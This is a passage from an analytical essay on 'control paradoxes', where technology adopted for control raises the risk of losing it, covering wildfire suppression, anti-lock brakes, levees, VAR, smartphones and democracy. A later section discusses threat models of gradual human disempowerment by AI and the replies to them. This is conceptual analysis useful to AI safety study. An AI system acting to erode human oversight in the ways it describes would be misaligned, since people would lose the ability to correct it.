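*Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) describes a second effect, which occurs even without a build-up of fuel. Firefighters can easily put out mild fires but can do little about the most intense ones, so the fires that escape them are mostly severe, even in the first year of a new firefighting policy. The paper calls this the suppression bias and compares it to the overuse of antibiotics, which kills the weaker bacteria and leaves the resistant ones.

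The researchers simulated millions of fires because the bias is hard to measure in real forests, almost none of which are entirely free of firefighting. They simulated each fire under five policies, keeping its weather, fuel and starting day the same. The policies ranged from no suppression to maximum suppression, in which firefighters reach every fire within an hour. One policy, which they call progressive suppression, let mild fires burn and concentrated on the more intense fires that people can still contain.

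The main results were:

- With maximum suppression, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was on average more than twice as large as with no suppression.
- Average severity rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 3. Without suppression, it would take about 102 years of drying under a high-emissions climate scenario to raise it as much.
- As the climate dried, the area burned each year doubled every 14 years with maximum suppression and every 39 years with none.
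- With maximum suppression, the largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the area burned, compared with 4% when nobody fought the fires.
- Progressive suppression reduced the share that burned at high severity by about 15 to 17%.

These figures are compatible with a benefit from firefighting. Suppose that 10,000 hectares would burn without firefighting, 20% of them severely, and that only 2,000 burn with it, 45% of them severely. The severe share more than doubles, but the severely burned area falls from 2,000 hectares to 900. The doubling times are also compatible with a benefit, because the area burned under maximum suppression grows quickly from a much lower level. In the simulation, firefighters can slow or stop a fire but can't make it larger, so the area burned with suppression can approach the area burned without it but never exceed it.

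By itself, the suppression bias therefore shows only that firefighting controls mild fires much better than severe ones, not that it makes people lose control of wildfire. Accumulated fuel could change that conclusion, but Kreider and colleagues left it out when they compared policies. No simulated fire in that comparison affected the fires of later years, so they think their results probably underestimate the harm.

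Evidence from tree rings suggests that many North American forests now get much less fire than they once did. In 2025, Sean Parks, who also worked on the simulation, and his colleagues reported on more than 1,800 places where scars in tree rings record past fires. About 6% of these places burned in 2020, a record fire year by recent standards. The same share burned in an average year before 1880, and 29% burned in 1748. So a lot of fuel has probably gone unburned, although we can't tell from the scars how much this adds to the severity of today's fires.

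Firefighting can still greatly reduce the area burned. An older simulation study of Mediterranean landscapes, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, found that strong, active suppression reduced it by up to about 89%. A weaker strategy, which relied on stopping fires when opportunities arose, reduced it by only 9 to 11%.

### Driving less carefully

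Researchers call it risk compensation when a safety device makes people less careful. The Flemish road safety centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006) gives the example of an airbag that reduces the risk of injury in a crash by 25%. Deaths won't necessarily fall by 25%, because drivers may change how they drive. If the airbag also reduced the risk of death per crash by 25%, but crashes became 10% more frequent, deaths would fall by 17.5% (0.75 × 1.10 = 0.825). Crashes would have to increase by more than a third for deaths to rise.

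In the 1975 study behind the Peltzman effect, Sam Peltzman tested engineering estimates that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without the devices that American safety rules required. He used trends from before the rules to predict how many people would have died without them, and the actual number was about the same. He found signs of fewer deaths inside cars but more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

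The result depends heavily on that prediction, because nobody could observe the same years without the rules. If Peltzman was right, drivers gained some control over their own safety, and pedestrians faced more danger as a result. That might be a control paradox for a government that wanted fewer road deaths, though it would not be one for the drivers.

The best-known experiment on risk compensation, which Aschenbrenner and Biehl describe in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, took place at a taxi company in Munich. It involved anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so that she can still steer. The brakes had done well in tests but were not yet common when the research began. Some of the company's taxis had them and some did not, but the taxis were otherwise the same.

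Over three years the taxis had 747 accidents. Taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Observers rode as passengers without knowing which brakes each taxi had, and found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more conflicts with other traffic.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl were testing a prediction of psychologist Gerald Wilde's risk homeostasis theory. According to this theory, people accept a certain level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it. Better brakes would therefore have no lasting effect on accidents unless they changed how much risk drivers were willing to take. The Munich results fit this prediction quite well. But even complete compensation would only return drivers to their original level of risk. For a control paradox,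 they would have to end up with a higher risk than before.

Taxi drivers may also be an extreme case, because they earn more by driving faster and soon learn what their brakes can do. The traffic safety consultant James Hedlund suggested that people are likely to compensate when they notice a safety measure, feel its effect, have a reason to change their behaviour and are free to do so. Anti-lock brakes meet all four conditions for a taxi driver in a hurry, but an airbag probably doesn't, because the driver never sees it. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), which also studied taxi drivers, found that those with anti-lock brakes followed the car ahead more closely, with no such change found for airbags.

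Outside taxi companies, compensation usually seems to be partial or too small to detect. The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that greater use of seat belts reduced total road deaths in the United States, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive less carefully. Anti-lock brakes have a more mixed record. In crash data from five American states, cars with these brakes were about 32% less likely to run into the car ahead on wet roads, but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. That increase could come from shorter stopping distances, which give the driver behind less time to react, rather than from careless driving.

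### Control over the river and control over the damage

Whether the town lost control by building its levee depends on what it wanted to control. Suppose the town can pay for repairs costing up to twice the original value of its property, and that nobody would have built more on the low ground without the levee.

| | Without the levee | With the levee, after eightfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that the river floods the low ground | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 |
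| Expected flood damage per year | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Yearly chance of damage that the town can't afford to repair | 0 | 1 in 100 |

The town controls the river better than before. But if it wanted to keep flood damage within what it could afford, it has gone from never losing control to losing it once a century on average. This is a control paradox because the dry land the town wanted from the levee also attracted the new buildings. Better control of the water and worse control of the cost of flood damage do not by themselves establish the paradox, because the comparison has to be about control of the same thing.

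Whether the levee led to a loss of control also depends on whose control is meant. A family that already lived on the low ground is now flooded a fifth as often. A family that moved there from a hill has gone from no risk to a risk of 1 in 100, but it didn't build the levee to control anything. The paradox applies to the town as a whole, or to a national government that pays for levees to reduce flood losses.

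A fire service that has to save a village tonight controls the fire better by putting it out. But if it puts out every fire in the forest for 50 years, it may face more fires that it can't stop.

### Early gains and late losses

*An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences* states that flood protection reduces the chance of flooding most clearly when it is new, and describes how settlement and complacency can follow. In the town, the levee cuts the expected loss from 0.05 to 0.01 on the day it is finished. If the value of property behind it then grows by 5.3% a year, it reaches eight times the original after 40 years. The expected loss stays below its old level for the first 31 years. If growth stops after 40 years, the total expected loss since the levee was built doesn't exceed what it would have been without the levee until about year 62.

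A council that reviewed the levee after 10 years would therefore judge it a great success. Property would still be worth less than twice its original value, so no flood could yet cause more damage than the town could afford. Over the whole 40 years, however, the chance of at least one unaffordable flood is about 24%. Both assessments use the same figures, so anyone who claims that a levee has improved control has to state the period.

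The council won't necessarily learn from experience either. If the chance of a flood is 1 in 100 each year, about two towns in three will go 40 years without one. Without the levee, only about one in eight would. A long period without floods makes the levee look better and makes people more confident about building. By contrast, a taxi driver can get used to new brakes within weeks, and a company with enough taxis can count the accidents within a few years.

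Ouazad and Kahn found a similar sequence when they simulated a single investment in levees. People were better off at first but worse off later, as the levees wore out and higher house prices used up the benefit. In their model, a government that could commit to a policy in advance built levees but let them gradually decay, so that people would not keep moving in.

By the time the loss appears, it may be too late to remove the protection. If the town removed its levee after 40 years, the yearly chance of a flood would return to 1 in 20 with eight times the property exposed, and the expected loss would rise from 0.08 to 0.40. The town might have been better off never building the levee, but it now needs the levee more than ever and has good reason to raise it. A fire service has the same problem in a forest where old fuel has built up. Kreider and colleagues recommend letting fires burn in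 mild weather when it is safe, lighting some fires deliberately, and continuing to put out fires near buildings.

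## How to tell a genuine control paradox from an apparent one

Whether the town's levee presents a control paradox depends on what the town wanted to control and on how many years one counts. Most disputed cases depend on details like these. Six questions, all taken from the definition, help to settle them:

1. Purpose: did the controller adopt the technology to get better control over this object?
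2. Object: is the control at risk control over that same object?
3. Controller: is whoever wanted more control also the one more likely to lose it?
4. Baseline: is the risk higher than it would be without the technology?
5. Cause: does the technology cause the extra risk, through the same feature that brings the gain?
6. Capacity: is the capacity to control at risk, or only direct control or the feeling of control?

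### What evidence answers them

The best evidence of a technology's purpose dates from before its adoption, such as meeting minutes, a tender or the text of a law. Later statements are weaker evidence, because buyers disappointed by a device may misremember what they wanted from it. To check whether the intended control and the lost control concern the same thing, it helps to write one sentence about what the technology was supposed to keep in a certain state, and another about what has become harder to keep in that state. If one sentence is about a river and the other is about repair bills, the comparison isn't finished, because they describe different things.

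To identify the controller, one has to find out who chose the technology and who can now change it or switch it off. These may be different parties. In Nyholm's terms, the owner of a phone may be able to monitor and steer it while only the manufacturer can update it. Losing control to somebody else can still be a paradox for the person who loses it, but only if she was the one who wanted more control.

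Researchers can test whether a device causes a loss of control by comparing similar users with and without it, or by switching it on and off at random. It also helps to know how much of the device's benefit a repair would remove, a question that decided the case of the Boeing 737 MAX.

The question about capacity is easy to get wrong because people are poor judges of their own control. In an experiment from psychologist Ellen Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975), office workers bought lottery tickets for $1. Those who had picked their own ticket wanted $8.67 on average to sell it, while those who had been given one wanted $1.96, even though picking a ticket did not improve the chance of winning. People can also make the opposite mistake and feel helpless when they could intervene.

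Chin and colleagues mention a framework by the psychologist Ellen Skinner that separates objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. A survey asking people whether they feel in control measures only subjective control. Measuring objective control requires testing what happens when people try to use it, such as by asking an operator to take over without warning or seeing whether a department that votes to remove its lights actually gets them removed.

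Losing direct control isn't enough to make a control paradox genuine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies this to humanity as a whole. According to the paper, people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action of the systems they use, and neither dependence nor a temporary interruption of control is disempowerment.

### The baseline problem

People often compare a technology with what they hoped it would do, with perfect control, or with a past that never existed. Karanasios, Upreti and Iannacci (2026), in *VAR was supposed to take the messy human element out of refereeing*, ask why video review in football has caused more of the controversies that it was supposed to end. Their examples include three disputed decisions in the quarter-finals of the 2026 World Cup, which show that video review has not ended controversy. Showing that it has increased controversy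 would require knowing how many decisions people would have disputed without it.

Some writers say that people never had control and so can't lose it. Chin and colleagues cite this argument about AI and a view from systems theory that outsiders can only "perturb" a political system. If people never had control over something, then *r*(0) = 1 in the notation of the definition, so no technology can raise the risk further and there is no control paradox about that object. But the argument goes too far if one applies it to everything. Chin and colleagues point out that without some notion of imperfect control, nobody could distinguish a government that can steer the economy towards its goals from one that can't.

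The right baseline is what would probably have happened without the technology, which may differ from what happened before it. Even without it, teams would have changed how they play football, and a town might have grown. The baseline can also include another technology. If a clinic would otherwise have bought an older machine, that machine is the baseline for its choice.

### Six verdicts

The answers lead to one of these verdicts:

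- *Genuine paradox*: the answer to every question supports it.
- *Trade-off*: the controller gave up a different good for better control, or gave up some control for a different good.
- *Transfer of control*: control passed to somebody else, and the party that wanted more control is not the one that lost it.
- *Ordinary failure*: something went wrong, but the technology did not raise the risk above the baseline, or did so only through a defect that people can repair while keeping most of the gain.
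- *Merely felt loss*: the controller still has the capacity, and has lost only direct control or the feeling of control.
- *Undetermined*: the evidence on at least one question is missing.

The same technology can create a genuine paradox in one case and only an apparent one in another, because it affects different people and different objects. The distinction also doesn't measure harm. A trade-off in which someone loses her privacy for life may be much worse than a genuine paradox about the temperature of her office.

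### Smartphones

Di Nucci's chapter on smartphones has the subtitle "Local Control and Global Control". Local control seems to cover what a phone helps its owner do, such as catching a train or finding a friend in a crowd. Meanwhile, other people may gain control over her. The publisher's description of sociologist Nicole Aschoff's book *The Smartphone Society* says that phones have connected people across continents and helped global justice movements, but have also led to unmonitored surveillance and to companies profiting from personal data. In the BINJ interview *In “The Smartphone Society,” Aschoff moves beyond moral panic*, Aschoff adds that a handful of companies make the phones and that people everywhere use the same few apps, so users in very different countries have a similarly unequal relationship with these companies.

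Suppose a woman buys a phone to find her way around a new city, and an app sells a record of her movements to advertisers. This is a trade-off, even if she would never have agreed to it had she read the terms.

The phone created a minute-by-minute record of her movements that nobody would otherwise have had, and the companies have controlled that record from the beginning. Because they did not take it over from her, this is only partly a transfer of control.

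Suppose a woman buys a phone to control who knows where she is. She might share her location with her sister when she walks home at night and hide it from a former partner. On most days this works better than anything she could do without a phone. But if the former partner gets her password, he can track her remotely, which he couldn't have done before. Both uses depend on the phone's ability to report her position at any moment. This would be a genuine paradox if she were more likely to lose control over who can find her with the phone than without it. To find out, one would need to know how often people in her position are tracked through their phones and how often people without phones are followed in other ways.

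Someone who buys a phone to organise her evenings and then spends them scrolling has lost control over the time she wanted to organise, so this may be a genuine control paradox. It would be fairly easy to test. Volunteers could write down their plans for each week, use a smartphone in some weeks and a basic phone in others, in random order, and then count how many plans they carried out. Asking them how much control they thought they had wouldn't be enough.

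### Video review in football

The laws of football give each match's referee "full authority" to enforce them (International Football Association Board [IFAB], *The Referee*). IFAB, which writes the laws, permanently added the video assistant referee (VAR) in March 2018. *Implementation of the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) as a Career Change-Event* (Samuel, Galily and colleagues, 2020) explains that VAR is meant to reduce serious errors in four areas: goals, penalties, direct red cards, and cards shown to the wrong player. The pressure to introduce it came mainly from club owners and the media.

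If the object of control is the correctness of these decisions, VAR has almost certainly improved control. In early trials covering 804 matches, accuracy in the four areas rose from 93% to 98.9%. *Video assistant referees (VAR)* (2020) covers 2,195 matches in 13 countries and reports a rise from 92.1% to 98.3%. The share of wrong decisions fell by more than three-quarters in both cases.

These figures compare the referee's first decision with the final one in the same match. A better baseline would be decisions made without VAR, because a referee who knows a colleague is watching the replay may take less care over the first decision, or leave a difficult one to the replay. This can't plausibly reverse the result, though. For VAR to have made final decisions worse, referees working without it would have to be right more than 98.3% of the time.

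Refereeing decisions in England also appear to have become more accurate after VAR was introduced, but the figures are less reliable than they look. Premier League's *VAR getting us more right decisions but fan experience can improve* gives 82% of decisions correct before VAR and 96% with it. The league's panel of assessors started work only in 2022, three years after VAR arrived. The 82% matches a figure that ESPN's *VAR in the Premier League a learning curve for everyone* attributes to the referees' own organisation, which put accuracy at 91% in the first season with VAR. Different people therefore seem to have assessed the decisions before and after. According to Sky Sports' *Premier League claims 96 per cent of referee decisions are correct*, the league did not publish the details.

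VAR also adds some errors. The Independent's *Premier League reveals the four interventions VAR has got wrong this season* reports that by the end of January in the 2024–25 season, the panel had judged 66 of VAR's 70 interventions correct. The other four led to wrong decisions, including a disallowed goal that should have stood. VAR failed to intervene in another nine cases when it should have, but referees would have made those mistakes without VAR too.

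If relying on VAR had made referees worse, their first decisions should have become less accurate, but there is no sign of this. According to Premier League figures, referees get 86% of decisions right before any video check, compared with 82% before VAR was introduced, though the change of assessors also affects this comparison. In March 2026, *Four more Premier League referee errors identified* reported that the figure had stayed at about 86% since the start of the previous season.

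Johansen, Byrkjedal and colleagues (2026), in *When technology meets judgment*, used a better baseline by comparing the Premier League with the Championship, the division below, which had no VAR, before and after the Premier League adopted it. Relative to the Championship, penalties in the Premier League rose by 0.07 per match, or about 27 a season. But the Premier League average rose only from 0.27 to 0.28, while the Championship average fell from 0.24 to 0.18. Most of the difference therefore comes from a fall in the league without VAR, which could have other causes. We also can't tell from a count of penalties whether referees gave the right ones, and Johansen and colleagues note that in many handball cases it is hard to say what the right decision is.

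The referee's authority is a different object of control, and the referee is a different controller, because referees did not adopt VAR. They formally keep the last word, but Il Foglio's *Referee, then I am. Orsato’s anthropocentric revolution* (2026) complains that Italian referees lost all their authority to the machine. Of the 11 Israeli referees whom Samuel and colleagues asked, three judged the change favourably, four were neutral and four judged it negatively, although the group felt under less pressure during matches. *Football referees issue more yellow cards following VAR interventions* (Samuel, Galily and colleagues, 2024) examined 120 interventions over penalties. Referees showed more yellow cards afterwards, but the number of fouls did not change significantly. They may have been trying to reassert their authority, or players may simply protest more after a long video check.

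If referees have lost some control of the match, it seems to have passed to the officials watching the screens. This is not a paradox for the football authorities, who wanted correct decisions and got more of them. The Italian newspaper also welcomes a recent change, associated with the former referee Daniele Orsato, under which VAR will seldom correct the referee. If the authorities can cut back VAR like this, they still have overall control of it.

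Public trust is the most promising place to look for a genuine paradox. According to Samuel and colleagues, VAR was also meant to make football seem fairer. Replays that reveal a missed foul also reveal tiny infringements that nobody used to notice. Karanasios and colleagues describe a World Cup match in which fans distrusted a decision because a technical fault had prevented the usual graphic from appearing, although FIFA said the check had worked. If replays correct more errors but leave fans less convinced that results are fair, the authorities have lost control over something they wanted to improve. Whether this has happened is undetermined without surveys of fans in leagues with and without VAR.

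### Representative democracy

Di Nucci extends the control paradox to politics. According to the publisher's summary, people delegate power to representatives to improve democratic government, but recent populist uprisings show that many voters feel disempowered and neglected. Their lack of direct control may be one cause of populism, according to the summary, and a better understanding of delegation might help.

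The summary mainly describes a feeling of having lost control. Voters who delegate control to a parliament can still have control without voting on each law, as long as they can replace the parliament and the new one can change course. Feeling a loss of control does not establish that they have lost this ability.

Electing representatives can certainly give voters less control than voting on each issue would. Suppose five people vote for a mayor. One candidate promises to build a bridge, a school and a stadium. The other would build none of them. Each voter picks the candidate she agrees with on more issues:

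| Voter | Bridge | School | Stadium | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | yes | no | the builder |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | the builder |
| Carla | no | yes | yes | the builder |
| David | no | no | no | the opponent |
| Eva | no | no | no | the opponent |

The builder wins by three votes to two and builds everything, although three of the five voters oppose each project. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. It shows that this can happen, but not how often, and it leaves out the advantages of delegating. If only the mayor has time to study the plans, direct votes might produce a bridge that falls down. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also think it unclear whether direct democracy would satisfy citizens better in the long run, partly because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural change.

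A useful test would compare how often laws match what most people want in places that differ mainly in how much lawmaking they delegate. About half of American states let citizens put proposed laws to a popular vote, so these states can be compared with the rest, though the two groups differ in many other ways.

The purpose of representation is even harder to establish than the baseline. In most countries nobody alive chose representation over direct democracy, and the people who did choose it had mixed reasons. James Madison defended it in 1787 partly because elected representatives might judge the public good better than the public itself. Having less say is a trade-off for voters if the aim was wiser laws, but it might be a paradox if the aim was to give them more control over the laws.

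"Take back control", the slogan of the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, concerned a different delegation of power, mainly the powers Britain shared with other member states. A country that joins such a union trades sole control over some of its own rules for a share of control over every member's rules. Leaving returned those powers mostly to Parliament in London, so British voters still exercise them through representatives. If voters wanted more direct control, they gained little apart from the referendum itself.

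At most, we can say that people do feel a loss of control and that the paradox may be genuine. Telling voters that they only feel powerless would be a mistake, because Anna and her neighbours do get three projects that most of them oppose.

### Society-wide reliance on AI

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system trying to seize power. People influence the economy and the state by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the economy and the state need them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it can't neglect them completely. If AI does their work more cheaply, that need disappears. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

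Competition would make it hard to keep humans making the decisions, since a firm that insists on this may lose to one that doesn't. The losses could also reinforce one another, for instance if firms that no longer need workers used their wealth to influence laws. People might stay rich but control a shrinking share of what happens or, worse, be unable to secure even food and shelter.

A control paradox requires that somebody adopted AI to control the thing now at risk. Much of the pressure to adopt AI that Kulveit and colleagues describe comes from competition and cost. A firm that uses AI to survive against its rivals isn't trying to improve humanity's control over the economy, and humanity as a whole makes no decision to adopt AI.

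Governments fit the definition better. One of their motives for automating, according to Kulveit and colleagues, is that AI officials would be more predictable than human ones, because they would not take bribes, build up their own power or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. Suppose a government automates its ministries for this reason, and they become so fast and complicated that no minister can tell what they are doing. The government would then have lost control over the administration it wanted to control better. This could be a genuine paradox even if some other parts of the argument are wrong.

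*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply, focuses on who would lose control. Workers in the United States get roughly 60% of national income. If AI did all the work and owned nothing, that share would go to the machines' owners, who could be taxed. Humans as a group would still receive all of it, but people without property would lose influence to people with it. The paper's guess is that a small group of humans gaining extreme power is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to AI that does what its developers intend. If a small group did gain that power, control would be transferred between humans, but the people outside the group would still lose it.

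The same reply also questions how much control people have to begin with. It argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to AI that shares their aims could give them more effective control over their situation, much as Di Nucci argues about delegation in general. The reply treats the danger as more serious if the AI doesn't share those aims. It also presents a version of the paradox as more convincing than expected, in which people come to accept AI systems that pursue worthless goals and don't want to hear about what they are losing.

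Another answer accepts the loss but denies that it must be bad. In a comment on Kulveit (2025), Matthew Barnett points out that the aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. But whether a loss of control is bad is a separate question from whether it is a control paradox. If the aristocrats adopted steam engines to keep control of their estates and lost that control as a result, it would have been a control paradox for them, even if everyone else welcomed it.

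Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts the causal story. Accounts like this one include feedback that worsens the problem but none that restrains it, and they show a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička infers from history that people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight over it, and borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. This is a good reason to doubt that the outcome is inevitable, but a weaker one to doubt that AI raises the risk, because resistance can fail and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to face strong incentives to give in.

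*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people can mostly wait and respond to problems as they appear, with the help of AI, because the process would be slow and visible. *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* treats leaving the problem to future AI as one of several ways researchers avoid thinking about it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) argues that the ability to respond may decay. People could keep their votes and formal authority while the real decisions move elsewhere, and each round of delegation would leave them less able to contest the next.

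This makes capacity the most important thing to measure. One would have to check whether governments still change what they do when voters change what they want. Counting elections wouldn't reveal the change, because elections might continue as before. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of this sort, along with the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the amount it spends without supervision. Until somebody collects such figures over several years, we won't know whether humanity as a whole faces a genuine control paradox.

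### Verdicts on the earlier cases

The same questions apply to the cases in the earlier sections. Some of the "genuine" labels in this table are based on invented figures, which show only that a paradox is possible.

| Case | Verdict | Deciding question |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic corridor lights | Merely felt loss: the department can still replace them | Capacity |
| Central heating run by one computer | Genuine, on the invented figures | Baseline |
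| Speed controller without an override | Genuine, on the invented figures, if the driver wanted control in emergencies | Object |
| Automated car for a keen driver | Trade-off between driving and getting about | Object |
| AI agent that answers a researcher's mail | Trade-off, if she mainly wanted to save time | Purpose |
| AI avatars | Undetermined: only control over the process has clearly fallen | Object |
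| Remotely piloted drones | Merely felt loss, as regards each strike | Capacity |
| Autonomous weapons | Undetermined: it is unclear whether users control who gets hurt better without them | Baseline |
| Cockpit automation and Air France 447 | Ordinary failure: flying has probably become safer overall | Baseline |
| Air defence systems | Undetermined: accidents alone can't show the difference | Baseline |
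| AI in colonoscopy | Undetermined: other changes could explain the drop | Cause |
| Zirconium liners in the Fermi reactor | Ordinary failure: the guides they covered served no useful purpose | Cause |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Ordinary failure: a repair cost little of the gain | Cause |
| Levees | Genuine for the invented town, undetermined for many real ones | Baseline |
| Putting out every forest fire | Undetermined: it depends on how much fuel builds up | Baseline |
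| Anti-lock brakes in taxis | Undetermined: the difference in accidents could be chance | Baseline |
| Monitoring tools added to AI | Undetermined: direct comparisons are missing | Baseline |

### Can redescribing the object produce any verdict?

One objection is that a trade-off and a control paradox differ only in how one describes what is being controlled. The same objection applies to the other verdicts. Video review is a success if what is being controlled is the correctness of decisions, a transfer of control if it is authority over the match, and possibly a paradox if it is public trust.

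Two descriptions of Di Nucci's book illustrate the problem, because they differ on why people delegate to representatives. In one, the aim is to improve democratic government, so voters' lack of direct control over policy might be a sign that the plan has gone wrong. In the other, the aim is to have a central group of experts run the country, which makes voters' lack of direct control part of the plan.

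The remedy is again to define the object of control by what the controller wanted when adopting the technology, and to do this before looking at the results. This is easy for VAR because the rules list the four kinds of decision it can review. Critics of VAR's other effects may be right, but those effects are drawbacks, and the critics have to argue that they outweigh the benefit.

Groups with mixed motives, like the town council that made speed controllers compulsory, remain difficult. Imagine a league of 20 clubs that needs 14 votes to introduce video review. Ten clubs vote for it because they want fewer wrong decisions, five because they want fewer arguments, and five vote against. The proposal passes, but only because both groups supported it. If video review then reduces errors but causes more arguments, it has succeeded for ten clubs and may be a paradox for five. There is no further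 fact about what the league as a whole wanted. If 14 clubs had voted for accuracy and only one for fewer arguments, it would be fair to treat accuracy as the league's purpose, since those 14 votes would have been enough to pass the proposal.

Stated purposes can also be false. A government that says it is installing cameras to prevent crime may mainly want to watch its opponents, and its internal documents would then be better evidence than its press releases. Some buyers never had a clear purpose. Giving a separate verdict for each plausible purpose is then more honest than choosing the one that makes the best story.

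People also often keep a technology for reasons unrelated to why they adopted it, and each decision to renew or extend it is a new adoption with its own purpose and baseline. The invented town's first levee was a control paradox. A council that raises the levee 40 years later is making the same kind of decision for the same reason, but it faces no paradox if the extra height attracts no more building. The risk will then be lower than if the levee had stayed at its old height.
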